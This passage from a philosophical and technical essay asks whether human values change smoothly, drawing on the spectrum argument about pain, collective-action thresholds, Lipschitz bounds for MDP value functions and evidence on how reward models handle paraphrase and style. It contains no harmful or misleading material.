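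In this formula, the largest drop in intensity that extra years can make up for is just under I/(1 + t), which is about 33 points after two years of torture but only about 1 point after 99 years. So for every pain, extra years can make up for some drop in intensity, but no single size of drop works for all pains. Broome compares this to an arrow in flight. At every point in its flight the arrow has some distance left to go, but that distance has no fixed minimum, so the arrow reaches its target.

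Carlson accepts that shrinking steps would block the argument but considers this a technical flaw. We can instead assume that there is one size of drop that extra years can always outweigh, which seems just as plausible. Pummer's Tradeoffs does this by fixing the meaning of "slight". Carlson also doubts that people can distinguish infinitely many intensities, and if they can't, the steps can't keep shrinking.

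Broome disagrees about the plausibility. He discusses a parallel argument by Derek Parfit, which starts with many people who have excellent lives. At each step there are many more people whose lives are slightly worse, until we reach a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. The argument concludes that this last population would be better than the first, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Broome argues that "there is always some drop that numbers can outweigh" and "there is some drop that numbers can always outweigh" differ too subtly for people to tell them apart reliably by intuition. People who think they find the second, stronger claim obvious may be responding to the first.

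That's a good reason not to treat Tradeoffs as self-evident, but denying it still has a drawback. Broome considers whether wellbeing might come in tiny discrete units, and replies that the premise would then fail only for populations far larger than any we could have. This reply works for units on the scale of quantum physics, but with intensities that people can tell apart, the premise can fail at much smaller numbers. If the intensities are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, our formula makes 99 years at intensity 100 worse than any number of years at intensity 99.

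The formula doesn't require any intensity at which pain changes in kind. Where the chain must break depends on where it starts, as Broome also notes for populations. Two years at intensity 1.2 score 0.8, and hangnail pain is worse than that once it lasts more than four years. The formula also doesn't require the strict priority of someone who always puts soot first. Its ranking is continuous, complete and transitive.

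### What a Lipschitz bound rules out

The formula even satisfies a Lipschitz bound, with L = 100, if the distance between two pains is the difference in intensity plus the difference in years. At a fixed duration, one point of intensity changes the badness by less than 1, and an extra year changes it by at most 100. The bound limits how much the badness can change at each step, but it doesn't guarantee that extra years can always outweigh a drop in intensity.

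The bound is also compatible with Hangnails for Torture. Multiplying intensity I by years t gives a ranking on which Hangnails for Torture is true. The utility log(1 + I·t) represents that ranking and satisfies the bound with L = 100 for intensities from 1 to 100. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't determine whether enough hangnails are worse than torture.

But a Lipschitz bound restricts how we can reject that conclusion. If no amount of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture, the badness of hangnail pain has a ceiling h. On our metric, t years of torture are always 99 units away from t years of hangnail pain, so the badness of torture can never exceed h + 99L, even if the torture lasts forever. The bound therefore rules out the view that the badness of hangnail pain levels off while the badness of torture grows without limit.

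We could avoid this by changing the metric. Our distance between torture and a hangnail is the same whether they last a day or a century. If we instead add up the difference in intensity over the whole period, the two pains are further apart the longer they last. We could then define the badness of a pain of intensity I lasting t years as t/(1 + t), plus (I − 50)·t if I is above 50. This function satisfies the new bound with L = 1, hangnail pain never scores more than 1, and torture gets worse without limit as it continues. However, a million years of pain score about a million at intensity 51 and only about 1 at intensity 50.

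We might reply that a million years of slightly worse pain isn't a slight difference. In *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer answers a similar reply about populations by lowering quality of life slightly for one person at a time. If no number of extra people can make up for slightly lowering everyone's quality of life, then Transitivity implies that at some step no number of extra people can make up for one person's slight loss.

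### When a million more years hardly matter

Pummer calls the view behind the formula I·t/(1 + t) Limited Sensitivity to Duration, and objects that making a pain vastly longer would make it vastly worse. The formula gives a thousand years of torture a badness of 99.9 and a million years 99.9999, so the extra 999,000 years add about as much as the first nine hours.

Pummer credits a further example to Caspar Hare. Suppose you must choose between two deals, each decided by a fair coin:

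| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter pain | you die immediately | n years of pain, then death |
| Longer pain | you eat a candy bar, then die | the same pain for m times as long, then death |

Suppose the candy bar is worth 0.01 points and the pain is 10,000 years of torture. Under our formula, all further years of torture together add less than 0.01 points. If we treat the scores as utilities for gambles, you should choose the longer pain to get the candy bar, even if it lasts a billion times as long. Yet it seems that you should choose the shorter pain if m is large enough.

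To avoid this, badness could level off more slowly, following the formula I·t/(k + t), where k is the number of years a pain takes to reach half its maximum badness. If k is a million, the candy bar is no longer the better choice after 10,000 years of torture. But two years of torture now have a badness of only 0.0002, and hangnail pain is worse once it lasts more than about 200 years. To keep hangnail pain from ever being worse than two years of torture, k can be at most 198. More complicated formulas could make hangnail pain level off sooner than torture. But as long as utilities are ordinary numbers, hangnail pain can only stay less bad than two years of torture if its badness has a ceiling, so some version of Hare's example will always apply to it.

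A defender of the formula could reasonably say that nobody has reliable intuitions about 10,000 years of torture. But the same doubt applies to our intuition that no number of years with a hangnail could be worse than two years of torture. Someone who dismisses Hare's example on these grounds therefore has much less reason to reject Hangnails for Torture.

Pummer argues that anyone who rejects Tradeoffs is committed to Hypersensitivity. Our formula does imply Hypersensitivity, but only in a mild form. After 100 years of torture, lowering the intensity by one point makes as much difference as all the years still to come, because both are worth 0.99 points. Pummer's later paper treats hypersensitivity as a matter of degree that depends partly on how large these differences are, and here they are tiny. A slight change in intensity can outweigh any number of extra years because the extra years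 hardly matter by then. A Lipschitz bound limits how much a slight change can matter in absolute terms, so it allows this kind of Hypersensitivity.

### Which abrupt breaks are unavoidable?

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, prove which breaks a sequence of small steps must contain. They call one good strongly superior to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other. It is weakly superior if some number of units is better than any number of units of the other. In one of their examples, each extra unit of a good adds half as much value as the unit before:

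| Good | One unit | Two units | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A is strongly superior to C, because one unit of A is worth 5 and no amount of C is worth more than 4. But A is not strongly superior to B, nor B to C. Three units of B are worth 5.25, which is more than one unit of A, and three units of C are worth 3.5, which is more than one unit of B.

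Weak breaks are harder to avoid. In this example there is one at each step, since two units of A are better than any amount of B, and two units of B are better than any amount of C. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that every finite sequence must contain at least one weak break if its first member is weakly superior to its last. Without one, enough of B could match any amount of A, and enough of C could match any amount of B. Enough of C could then match any amount of A, so A wouldn't be superior to C at all. (This assumes a complete ranking, but they prove a similar result for partial ones.)

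A condition called Independence makes even a strong break unavoidable. It requires that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Three units of B are better than one unit of A, and three units of C are better than each unit of B. By Independence, nine units of C should therefore be at least as good as one unit of A, but they are worth less than 4. We can avoid strong breaks only if the value of an extra unit depends on how many there already are.

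*Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding 2020) applies the result about strong breaks to suffering. Suppose three seconds of torture are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second isn't. Then we can go from a stubbed toe to one, two and three seconds of torture without a strong break at any step. This is correct, but the essay doesn't mention that a weak break is unavoidable. If we fill the large gap between a stubbed toe and a second of torture with many slightly different pains, enough of one of them must be worse than any amount of the next milder one.

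Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that we could either conclude that a series of slight worsenings never leads from a superior good to an inferior one, or accept that one thing can be weakly superior to another that is only slightly worse. Our pain formula shows that the second option is compatible with a Lipschitz bound. The formula has a weak break at every one-point drop in intensity, but at a fixed duration none of these drops changes the badness by as much as a point. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find the second option less plausible for pleasures that differ slightly in intensity than for a theory of welfare that includes many different goods.

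### Vagueness, parity and "almost worse"

Many philosophers have noticed that the pain spectrum resembles the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to make a heap stop being a heap, so a single grain should still be a heap. The version that doesn't use Transitivity is a sorites argument, as Pummer agrees. So perhaps there is no exact intensity below which pain can never be worse than two years of torture, just as there is no exact number of grains in the smallest heap.

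Pummer doubts that this helps much. "Heap" and "not a heap" can be two descriptions of the same borderline pile, so nothing important depends on which we choose. But "worse than the torture" and "not worse than the torture" seem to describe different states of affairs. If there is a break between them, it is no less strange because we can't say where it is. Pummer compares this to a hundred worlds with exactly the same natural features, of which 99 are very good and one isn't good at all. That difference would be no less baffling if nothing settled which world was the exception.

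Broome adds that a sorites argument isn't always a sign of vagueness. If we line up coins by weight so that no scale can distinguish neighbours, there is a sharp cutoff between those heavier than average and the rest, but nobody can find it, and it seems that whenever one coin is heavier than average, so is the next. Vagueness still helps the formula, because nobody has to defend 66.7 as the exact limit. As with the weight of a constraint against killing, an error in the number has a limited effect when value changes smoothly around it.

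Another response uses what Ruth Chang calls parity and Parfit called imprecise equality. Two things can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either, so a slight improvement to one needn't make it better than the other. If some of the longer, milder pains are on a par with the pains before them, Tradeoffs is false and the argument fails even if Transitivity holds. Pummer finds this only slightly more plausible than saying that the milder pain is always better, because it still means that no number of extra years could make the milder pain worse than the one before it.

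One case of parity isn't enough to avoid a contradiction if we think the hangnail pain at the end is definitely less bad than the torture. Suppose every step is for the worse except the one from J to K, which are on a par. Then K is no worse than the hangnail pain, the hangnail pain is less bad than the torture, and the torture is no worse than J. So K is less bad than J, which means they aren't on a par. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, credit this result to Toby Handfield, who also showed that two cases of parity are enough.

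Parity also leaves something unexplained. When people compare Bach's genius with Einstein's, they hesitate or disagree. They don't hesitate much over neighbouring pains, and nearly all of them say the longer one is worse. Hájek and Rabinowicz propose that the longer pain is often "almost worse". They suppose that there are several reasonable ways to weigh the things that matter, each of which gives a complete ranking. One thing is worse than another if every reasonable ranking puts it lower, and almost worse if nearly all of them do. Adapted to four pains, where 1 is the torture and 4 is a very long hangnail, their example looks like this:

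| | First ranking | Second ranking | Third ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Least bad | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the three rankings make 2 worse than 1, two make 3 worse than 2, and two make 4 worse than 3, yet all three make the torture worse than the hangnail. The same thing happens in Condorcet's voting paradox, where majorities can prefer each option to the next and still prefer the last to the first. A longer sequence allows a larger majority at each step. With 101 pains and 100 rankings, each pain after the first can be worse than the one before it in 99 of the rankings, while the last is less bad than the first in all 100.

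Hájek and Rabinowicz concede that each complete ranking still needs a threshold, a step at which no increase in quantity makes up for the loss of quality. The threshold doesn't have to be a jump. The formula I·t/(k + t) gives two years of torture a score of 95 when k is 0.1, 67 when k is 1 and 17 when k is 10. All three versions satisfy a Lipschitz bound, and all three make the torture worse than any amount of hangnail pain. They differ on pain of intensity 50, which can become worse than the torture only when k is 10. Together they form a set of smooth utilities like the ones Ok and Weaver use to represent partial orders. But each still limits how bad a pain can become by lasting longer, so Pummer's objection applies to all three. The idea of "almost worse" explains why each step is so convincing but doesn't make the limit easier to accept.

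It also shows a danger of learning values only from comparisons between similar things. Suppose equal numbers of people hold each of the 100 rankings, and a researcher asks them only to compare neighbouring pains. At each step, 99% say that the next pain is worse, which the Bradley–Terry model converts to a difference of 4.6 on its scale. Over 100 steps this adds up to 460, so the model predicts with near certainty that people will call the last pain worse than the torture. In fact, all of them would call the torture worse, and the researcher could learn this by asking them to compare the first and last pains directly.

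## Do uncertainty and later consequences soften the jumps?

Even a real jump can affect decisions gradually if nobody knows exactly where it is. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. The fish population can recover from catches up to some limit, but it crashes if the villagers exceed that limit. Suppose the villagers would lose 100 points in a crash. Their best guess is that the limit is 500 fish a year, and their error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 fish.

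If H is the size of the drop, the expected loss from a catch is H times the probability that the catch exceeds the limit. One more fish raises that probability only by the chance that the limit lies exactly there. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this chance is highest at the best guess, so expected value falls at a rate of at most

H/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4·H/σ.

With H = 100 and σ = 5, the slope is about 8 points per fish at the best guess and much gentler further from it.

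| Planned catch | Expected cost of one more fish |
|---|---|
| 500 | 8.0 |
| 495 | 4.8 |
| 490 | 1.1 |
| 480 | 0.003 |

The value of a planned catch therefore satisfies a Lipschitz bound with L = 8 points per fish, although the value of what happens to the lake still jumps by 100 points. This bound holds only while the villagers remain this uncertain. If a biologist narrows the error to half a fish, the formula gives a maximum of 80 points per fish, and an estimate of L based on the villagers' earlier choices would be ten times too low.

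The error also has to be spread out. If the villagers think there is a 30% chance that the limit is exactly 500, because a warden once gave that figure, a jump of 30 points remains at 500.

Averaging over people has the same effect as averaging over one person's guesses. Suppose each resident's value for the town drops by 100 points once the hospital wait passes her limit, and these limits are normally distributed around four hours with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The residents' average value then falls by at most about 1.3 points per extra minute of waiting, even though every resident has a jump. The average would be the same in a town where every resident's value declined gradually along that curve.

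The council can tell these towns apart by asking residents to score a four-hour wait. It will get a mixture of 0s and 100s in the first town and 50s in the second. But if it asks each resident a single yes-or-no question, half may say yes in both towns. To tell the towns apart with yes-or-no questions, it would have to ask the same residents about several waits. The average is useful for choosing one wait for the whole town, but the council can't use it to predict how a particular resident will react to five more minutes.

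### Where the smoothing fails

A threshold stays sharp for someone who knows how far away it is. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, discuss a case by the philosopher Julia Nefsky in which a vending machine sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Two people have $5 and $10 to put in to feed some starving hikers, which is enough for three bars. A third person has only a quarter, which would bring the total to $15.25, still enough for only three bars. If the third person had no idea how much was in the machine, the quarter would have a 1 in 16 chance of completing the price of a bar. It would then be worth a sixteenth of a bar on average, which is 25 cents' worth at $4 a bar.

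Unbounded stakes are another problem, because the limit of 0.4·H/σ grows with H. If a crash could cause a loss of 2 points with probability ½, 4 points with probability ¼, 8 points with probability ⅛ and so on forever, each possibility would add 1 point to the expected loss, and the total would be infinite. Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* gives an infinite case with the opposite result. Infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many of them flip it. No single switch can turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so each person's expected effect is zero.

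Smoothing also fails for a villager who would not accept any amount of money in exchange for even a tiny risk to the lake. The probability of a crash still rises smoothly with the catch, but her preferences violate the Archimedean axiom, so they can't be represented by averaging utility numbers.

Finally, people may not weigh probabilities in proportion to their size. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 490 and 510, expected value falls by a steady 5 points per fish over that range. But Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 probability-weighting curve is infinitely steep at certainty, so for someone who weighs probabilities this way, uncertainty about the limit removes the jump without producing a Lipschitz bound.

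### Does one purchase make a difference?

Philosophers have argued about this kind of smoothing because of an objection to consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of acts make them right or wrong. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. Most purchases seem to change nothing, even if factory farming as a whole does great harm. Kagan replies that a shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected effect of a purchase is one chicken. The same holds for crates of any size, because the steps in a graph of chickens ordered against chickens sold are always as high as they are wide, which makes the average slope 1.

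Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total. If customers buy 67 chickens, none of them made a difference, since the butcher would have ordered two crates for 66 as well. If they buy 75, each of them made a difference, because the butcher would have ordered one fewer crate for 74. Kagan imagines a buyer who learns from a reliable source that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The expected harm of buying one is then zero, and Kagan accepts that consequentialists have no objection to it, apart from its influence on other people.

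Shoppers usually know more than nothing about the day's total, but less than they would after that phone call. If their uncertainty follows a normal distribution, we can calculate how uncertain they must be for the argument to hold.

| Standard deviation of the day's total | Expected effect if the likeliest total triggers an order | Expected effect if it is halfway between orders |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 chickens | 1.01 chickens | 0.99 chickens |
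| 6.25 chickens | 1.6 chickens | 0.4 chickens |
| 2.5 chickens | 4 chickens | under 0.0001 chickens |

Kagan's figure is accurate when the standard deviation is at least about half the gap between thresholds. With much less uncertainty, the correct figure depends on where the shopper is relative to the thresholds.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, argues that we often know roughly how far we are from a threshold. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning seems to imply that buying a T-shirt causes about one more to be printed, but Budolfson puts the expected effect at essentially zero. If sales are normally distributed around 15,000 with a standard deviation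 of 500, it is about 0.00000006 T-shirts. The figure is this small only if the normal distribution holds far from its mean. If there is a 1% chance that past sales don't predict this month's total, which could then be anything up to 50,000, the effect rises to about 0.001 T-shirts, still far below one.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains also have reliable buffers. Shops sell expired meat to dog food plants, and ranchers who lease grazing land from the government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, regardless of small changes in the price of beef.

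Hedden answers that buffers move the thresholds further apart without removing them. A purchase is then less likely to trigger a change, but any change will usually be larger. Lower profits might also keep someone out of the industry years later. We know Richard's threshold, but not even industry experts know how close the demand for chicken is to the next threshold. Hedden concedes that the argument would fail if thresholds tended to lie far from demand. A single seller might plan it that way, but Hedden sees little reason to expect this from many independent producers.

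I think Hedden is right that buffers alone don't make the expected effect negligible. If production follows sales in the long run, the steps have to add up to the whole change, and a shopper who doesn't know where they fall should expect an effect close to the average. The grazing permits raise a separate problem, because the average effect is small if ranchers wouldn't raise fewer cattle even after a large fall in demand. Only economic data can settle whether they would. However, an effect smaller than a whole chicken may be enough for Kagan's conclusion. Hedden points out that 0.01 chickens would be enough if one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred.

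Voting is different because polls show roughly where the threshold is. Suppose a million other people vote, and the forecast of the winning margin has a standard deviation of 20,000 votes. If the forecast is a tie, one more vote has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of changing the result. If the better candidate's victory is worth $100 million to the public, that vote is worth $2,000. If one candidate is forecast to win by 100,000 votes, the chance falls to about 1 in 13 billion and the vote is worth less than a cent.

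The argument also requires that a threshold exist. Kagan considers a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person, where the victim supposedly can't feel the difference any one switch makes. If no switch increased the pain, the expected harm from flipping each one would be zero. But Kagan and Hedden both argue that some switches must increase it, much as Voorhoeve and Binmore argued about the dial in Quinn's puzzle. If the full current harms the victim by 100 points, the average harm per switch is 0.1 points, and people who can't tell which switches matter should expect theirs to do about that much harm.

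### How later consequences make value steeper

Uncertainty about a threshold makes value change more gradually, but the passage of time can do the opposite. People value the state of a town partly for what it will lead to, and small differences can grow. Researchers study this with Markov decision processes, models in which the present state and the action taken determine the probabilities of the next state. The value of a state s is

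V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)],

where r(s) is how good this year is, s′ is next year's state, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is how much next year counts relative to this one.

Suppose r has Lipschitz constant L_r, and two towns that are a distance d apart this year will be at most K·d apart next year. This year they differ in value by at most L_r·d. Next year adds at most γK·L_r·d, the year after adds at most (γK)²·L_r·d, and so on. If γK is below 1, the sum is finite:

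|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L_r·d·(1 + γK + (γK)² + …) = L_r·d/(1 − γK).

The Lipschitz constant of V is therefore at most L_r/(1 − γK). With γ = 0.9, it depends on K as follows.

| K | Bound on the steepness of V, as a multiple of L_r |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 18 |
| 1.1 | 100 |
| 1.2 | none from this argument |

Part of this increase is only a change of scale. At γ = 0.9, a whole future is worth up to ten times as much as a single year, so V covers a range up to ten times as wide as r does. Relative to that wider range, V is at most 1.8 times as steep as r when K = 1.05, and at most ten times as steep when K = 1.1.

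When the future is random, defining K requires a distance between two probability distributions. The usual choice is the Wasserstein or Kantorovich distance, which is the smallest average distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. *Lipschitz Continuity of Value Functions in Markovian Decision Processes* (Hinderer, 2005) uses it to develop general tools for proving that value functions are Lipschitz.

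The way people act can also make the futures of neighbouring states differ more. *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making* (Rachelson and Lagoudakis, 2010) proves that the value of an action in a state has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_r/(1 − γL_p(1 + L_π)). Here L_p corresponds to K, and L_π is how sharply the decision-maker's actions change with the state. With γ = 0.9 and L_p = 1, raising L_π from 0 to 0.1 increases the bound from 10·L_r to 100·L_r. A hospital that opens an extra ward as soon as the wait passes four hours has no finite L_π, because its action changes abruptly at that threshold.

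The bound doesn't need this extra term if the decision-maker always takes the best action. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that L_r/(1 − γK) is enough in that case, with K measured for the same action in both states. Intuitively, someone in one state could copy the action that is best in the neighbouring state, so her prospects can't be much worse than they would be there. Her best action may still switch abruptly from one state to the next. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a version of this result that separates how strongly the next state depends on the present state and on the action.

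### When small differences grow too fast

If γK is 1 or more, the sum no longer gives a finite bound. Rachelson and Lagoudakis note that value might still be Lipschitz, since the argument assumes the worst case throughout. For example, two towns could become more and more different only in their air currents, which nobody cares about. But value can also fail to be Lipschitz. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) analyses a simple system that we can think of as a lake. Its clarity x runs from 0 to 1, next year's clarity is x^1.5, and the value of each year is x.

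A perfectly clear lake stays clear forever, so with γ = 0.9 it is worth 10 points. A lake with a clarity of 0.99 is almost as good this year, but its clarity falls to 0.56 within ten years and then approaches zero, so its total value is only 6.5 points. A difference of 0.01 points this year therefore becomes a difference of 3.5 points over the whole future. The slope of V grows without bound as clarity approaches 1, so V has no Lipschitz constant. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) reports that the Lipschitz assumption fails in many typical problems and proposes a weaker kind of smoothness.

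Even so, V doesn't jump. Harder and Peitz show that if no two states are more than a distance D apart and K is above 1/γ, V still has Hölder smoothness β = ln(1/γ)/ln K. For γ = 0.9 and K = 1.2, β is about 0.58. If two towns start a hundredth of D apart, their difference takes about 25 years to reach its maximum, and by then each year counts for only 7% as much as the present one. Discounting limits how much a small change can alter V, though less tightly than a Lipschitz bound would. V can still be very jagged. Harder and Peitz cite a proof that if the state changes from x to 4x(1 − x) each year and the value of a year is x, then V has no well-defined slope anywhere for any γ from ½ up to 1.

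Random disturbances can soften this by making the two futures overlap. They don't lower K, because the Wasserstein distance between two bell curves with the same spread is the distance between their centres, as the course notes *Lipschitz MDPs* show. Harder and Peitz prove that adding a little normally distributed noise at every step gives V a well-defined slope everywhere, if r is bounded and also has one everywhere. Their formula also implies a limit on the slope. If V varies by at most H and the noise has standard deviation σ, the future contributes at most γ·0.4·H/σ to the slope, which is the fishing village's limit multiplied by γ. For the lake, with noise of 0.01 in its clarity each year, V can't be steeper than about 360 points per unit of clarity.

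Noise in later years can't remove a jump in r itself, because V includes this year's r(s) in full. If a resident's value for a year drops by ten points when the wait passes four hours, V contains that drop too.

In the lake example, a resident can also care smoothly about whole histories but very unevenly about present states. We can define the distance between two histories as the sum of their yearly differences, discounted by γ. A resident who values each year by the lake's clarity then satisfies a Lipschitz bound over histories with L = 1, however the lake behaves, so all the extra steepness in V comes from how quickly the lake deteriorates.

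If the council asks her to value the lake as it is now, her answer will combine what she cares about with her forecast of how the lake will change. She might give up a great deal to raise the clarity from 0.99 to 1 because she expects, perhaps wrongly, that the lake will decline otherwise. The council would learn more by describing the clarity in every future year, asking her to compare those histories, and leaving the forecast to a biologist.

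## What do reward models show about human caring?

By the worst-case calculations, learning values that depend on ten quantities would take trillions of human comparisons, yet engineers train useful reward models on far fewer. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences between an AI assistant's replies, has 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing. Even if replies were just 100 words long and drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary, there would be 10^300 possible replies. A reward model that predicts people's choices between replies it never saw in training must be using some regularity, and smooth human caring is only one candidate.

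### How good are the predictions?

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that two open reward models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, score 87.0% and 83.0% on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Models in this benchmark must pick the best of more than two replies, so guessing would score below 50%.

These scores are weaker evidence of how much humans care than they appear to be. *RewardBench 2* (2025) classifies its metric as correctness rather than agreement with human judges, and the benchmark covers subjects such as mathematics and factual accuracy. A model can score well by recognising false answers, even if people would not mind them.

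Human preferences are harder to predict, partly because people disagree. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people judged pairs from HH-RLHF and agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. The dataset's own annotators agreed with researchers 63% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, 63% agreement would mean that each person had about a 75% chance of picking the more popular reply (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63). Even a model that always picked the more popular reply would then correctly predict only about 75% of individual answers.

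More data usually improves reward models, but the evidence for this often doesn't use human labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and one type of curve fitted the results well for every size. However, a larger reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment tests how well one network can learn another's scores, which could be much smoother than human judgments.

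The kind of data matters too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that its own curated mixture produced a better model than any popular open dataset or all of them combined. The added comparisons in the combined data may have contradicted each other or rewarded the wrong things. If the labels were consistent and accuracy depended only on smoothness, extra comparisons could only help, by bringing the judged replies closer to new ones.

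High benchmark scores also don't guarantee that a reward model is a good guide for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse AI systems. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) predicted how reward models would perform in use somewhat better, with a test of individual users' preferences. The correlation between reward models' ranks on this test and their ranks in use was 0.26 when they chose among finished replies and 0.37 when developers trained a system with them, where 1 would be a perfect match. For two other tests, the correlations were 0.03 to 0.14.

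### Four explanations for the same success

People's preferences may be smooth in the embedding, so that each comparison also gives information about nearby replies. Whether they are smooth depends on both the people and the embedding. For example, changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" can turn good medical advice into dangerous advice. Preferences then change very steeply if distance is measured in characters, but they could change gradually if the embedding puts the two replies far apart.

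Pretraining could explain why the embedding would separate the things people care about. Before anyone collects preferences, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing. It can better predict what people write after an insult or an overdose if it represents how insults differ from jokes and overdoses from normal doses.

Tao, Du and Li (2025) provide some support in *Limited Preference Data?*. They took embeddings of 4,096 numbers from a language model and trained a small network to score them, using only 1,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They then had the network pick the best of 16 replies and scored its picks with a separate reward model. The picks averaged 1.43, close to the 1.49 they got by retraining the whole language model. A thousand comparisons can't determine 4,096 independent weights, so the embedding must have made the task easier. But the language model,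 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been trained on human preferences, so the result doesn't show what pretraining alone can supply.

Another possibility is that the test items resemble the training items. The training and test parts of HH-RLHF come from the same source, so a model could do well on familiar kinds of request even if people's values changed abruptly everywhere else. *RewardBench 2* uses new prompts written by people, unlike the original RewardBench. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conventionally trained reward model scored 86.9% on the original and 67.9% on RewardBench 2. We can't attribute the whole drop to unfamiliar prompts, because RewardBench 2 also requires choosing among more than two replies, which is harder.

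Finally, a model may rely on cues such as length and formatting. A benchmark called RM-Bench tests this by varying the style of correct and incorrect replies. On easy items, style favours the correct reply, and on hard ones it favours the incorrect reply. Liu and colleagues give these scores, in per cent:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, usual training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
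| 8 billion parameters, usual training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |

Guessing would score 50% on each kind of item. The smaller model does worse than that on the hard ones, so style must be misleading it. The paper's method, DynaCF, repeatedly checks during training how much the model's preference changes when the preferred reply loses its formatting, padding or stock phrases, and gives less weight to comparisons where it changes a lot. This helps, but even the better model gets nearly half of the hard items wrong.

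Cues therefore explain part of the success on easy items, and the embedding probably explains part of the rest. None of these scores measures the contribution of smooth human preferences alone, because a model can use all four advantages at once.

### Changing the words but not the meaning

If an embedding measured only what people care about, a paraphrase would barely change a reply's score. *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 transformations that should preserve either the meaning of the text or the ranking of the replies. Every top model it tested from the original RewardBench was brittle under minor changes. AI models wrote some of the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand, so a few changes in score may have been justified.

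*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used stricter checks in a study of robots. Vision-language models, which process images and text, watched recordings of robots attempting tasks and scored each robot's progress from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the recording the same but reworded the instruction, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". One model gave the same recording a 1 with one wording and a 5 with the other.

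The benchmark contains 2,390 recordings and 21,673 paraphrases. The next table shows how often a model gave the same recording both a failing score (1 or 2) and a successful one (4 or 5).

| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action recast as a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |

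If distance measures only the robot's behaviour and the meaning of its task, these paraphrases are zero distance apart, so a change from 2 to 4 violates a Lipschitz bound for every L. The first three models are general-purpose and no longer the newest, while RoboReward-4B is smaller and was trained on scored robot recordings. Its stability suggests that relevant training matters more than size.

Changes in meaning probably don't explain the larger figures. Jeung and colleagues discarded a paraphrase if any of three AI models thought its meaning had changed. In a sample of 210, this filter caught 24 of the 25 paraphrases that human annotators objected to, leaving one bad paraphrase among the 169 that remained. At that rate, with about nine paraphrases per recording, roughly 5% of recordings would have at least one bad paraphrase. That is far below 30% or 61%, but it could account for some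 of RoboReward-4B's apparent contradictions.

A reward model can also be stable without being accurate. For example, a model that gave every recording a 3 would be perfectly consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely gave inconsistent scores when words were replaced with synonyms, but its average score was still a full point away from the human one, compared with a third of a point for RoboReward-4B.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for the cause of such reversals inside the network. The researchers started with pairs of replies that a reward model ranked correctly. They found the words that most affected each score, had GPT-4o replace them, and repeated this until the ranking flipped. Because they searched for reversals, their results don't show how often ordinary rewording causes one.

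They then used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A simple classifier using these features could tell reworded pairs that caused reversals from the originals with 92% to 95% accuracy on HH-RLHF, compared with 51% to 56%, barely better than guessing, when it used the raw activity.

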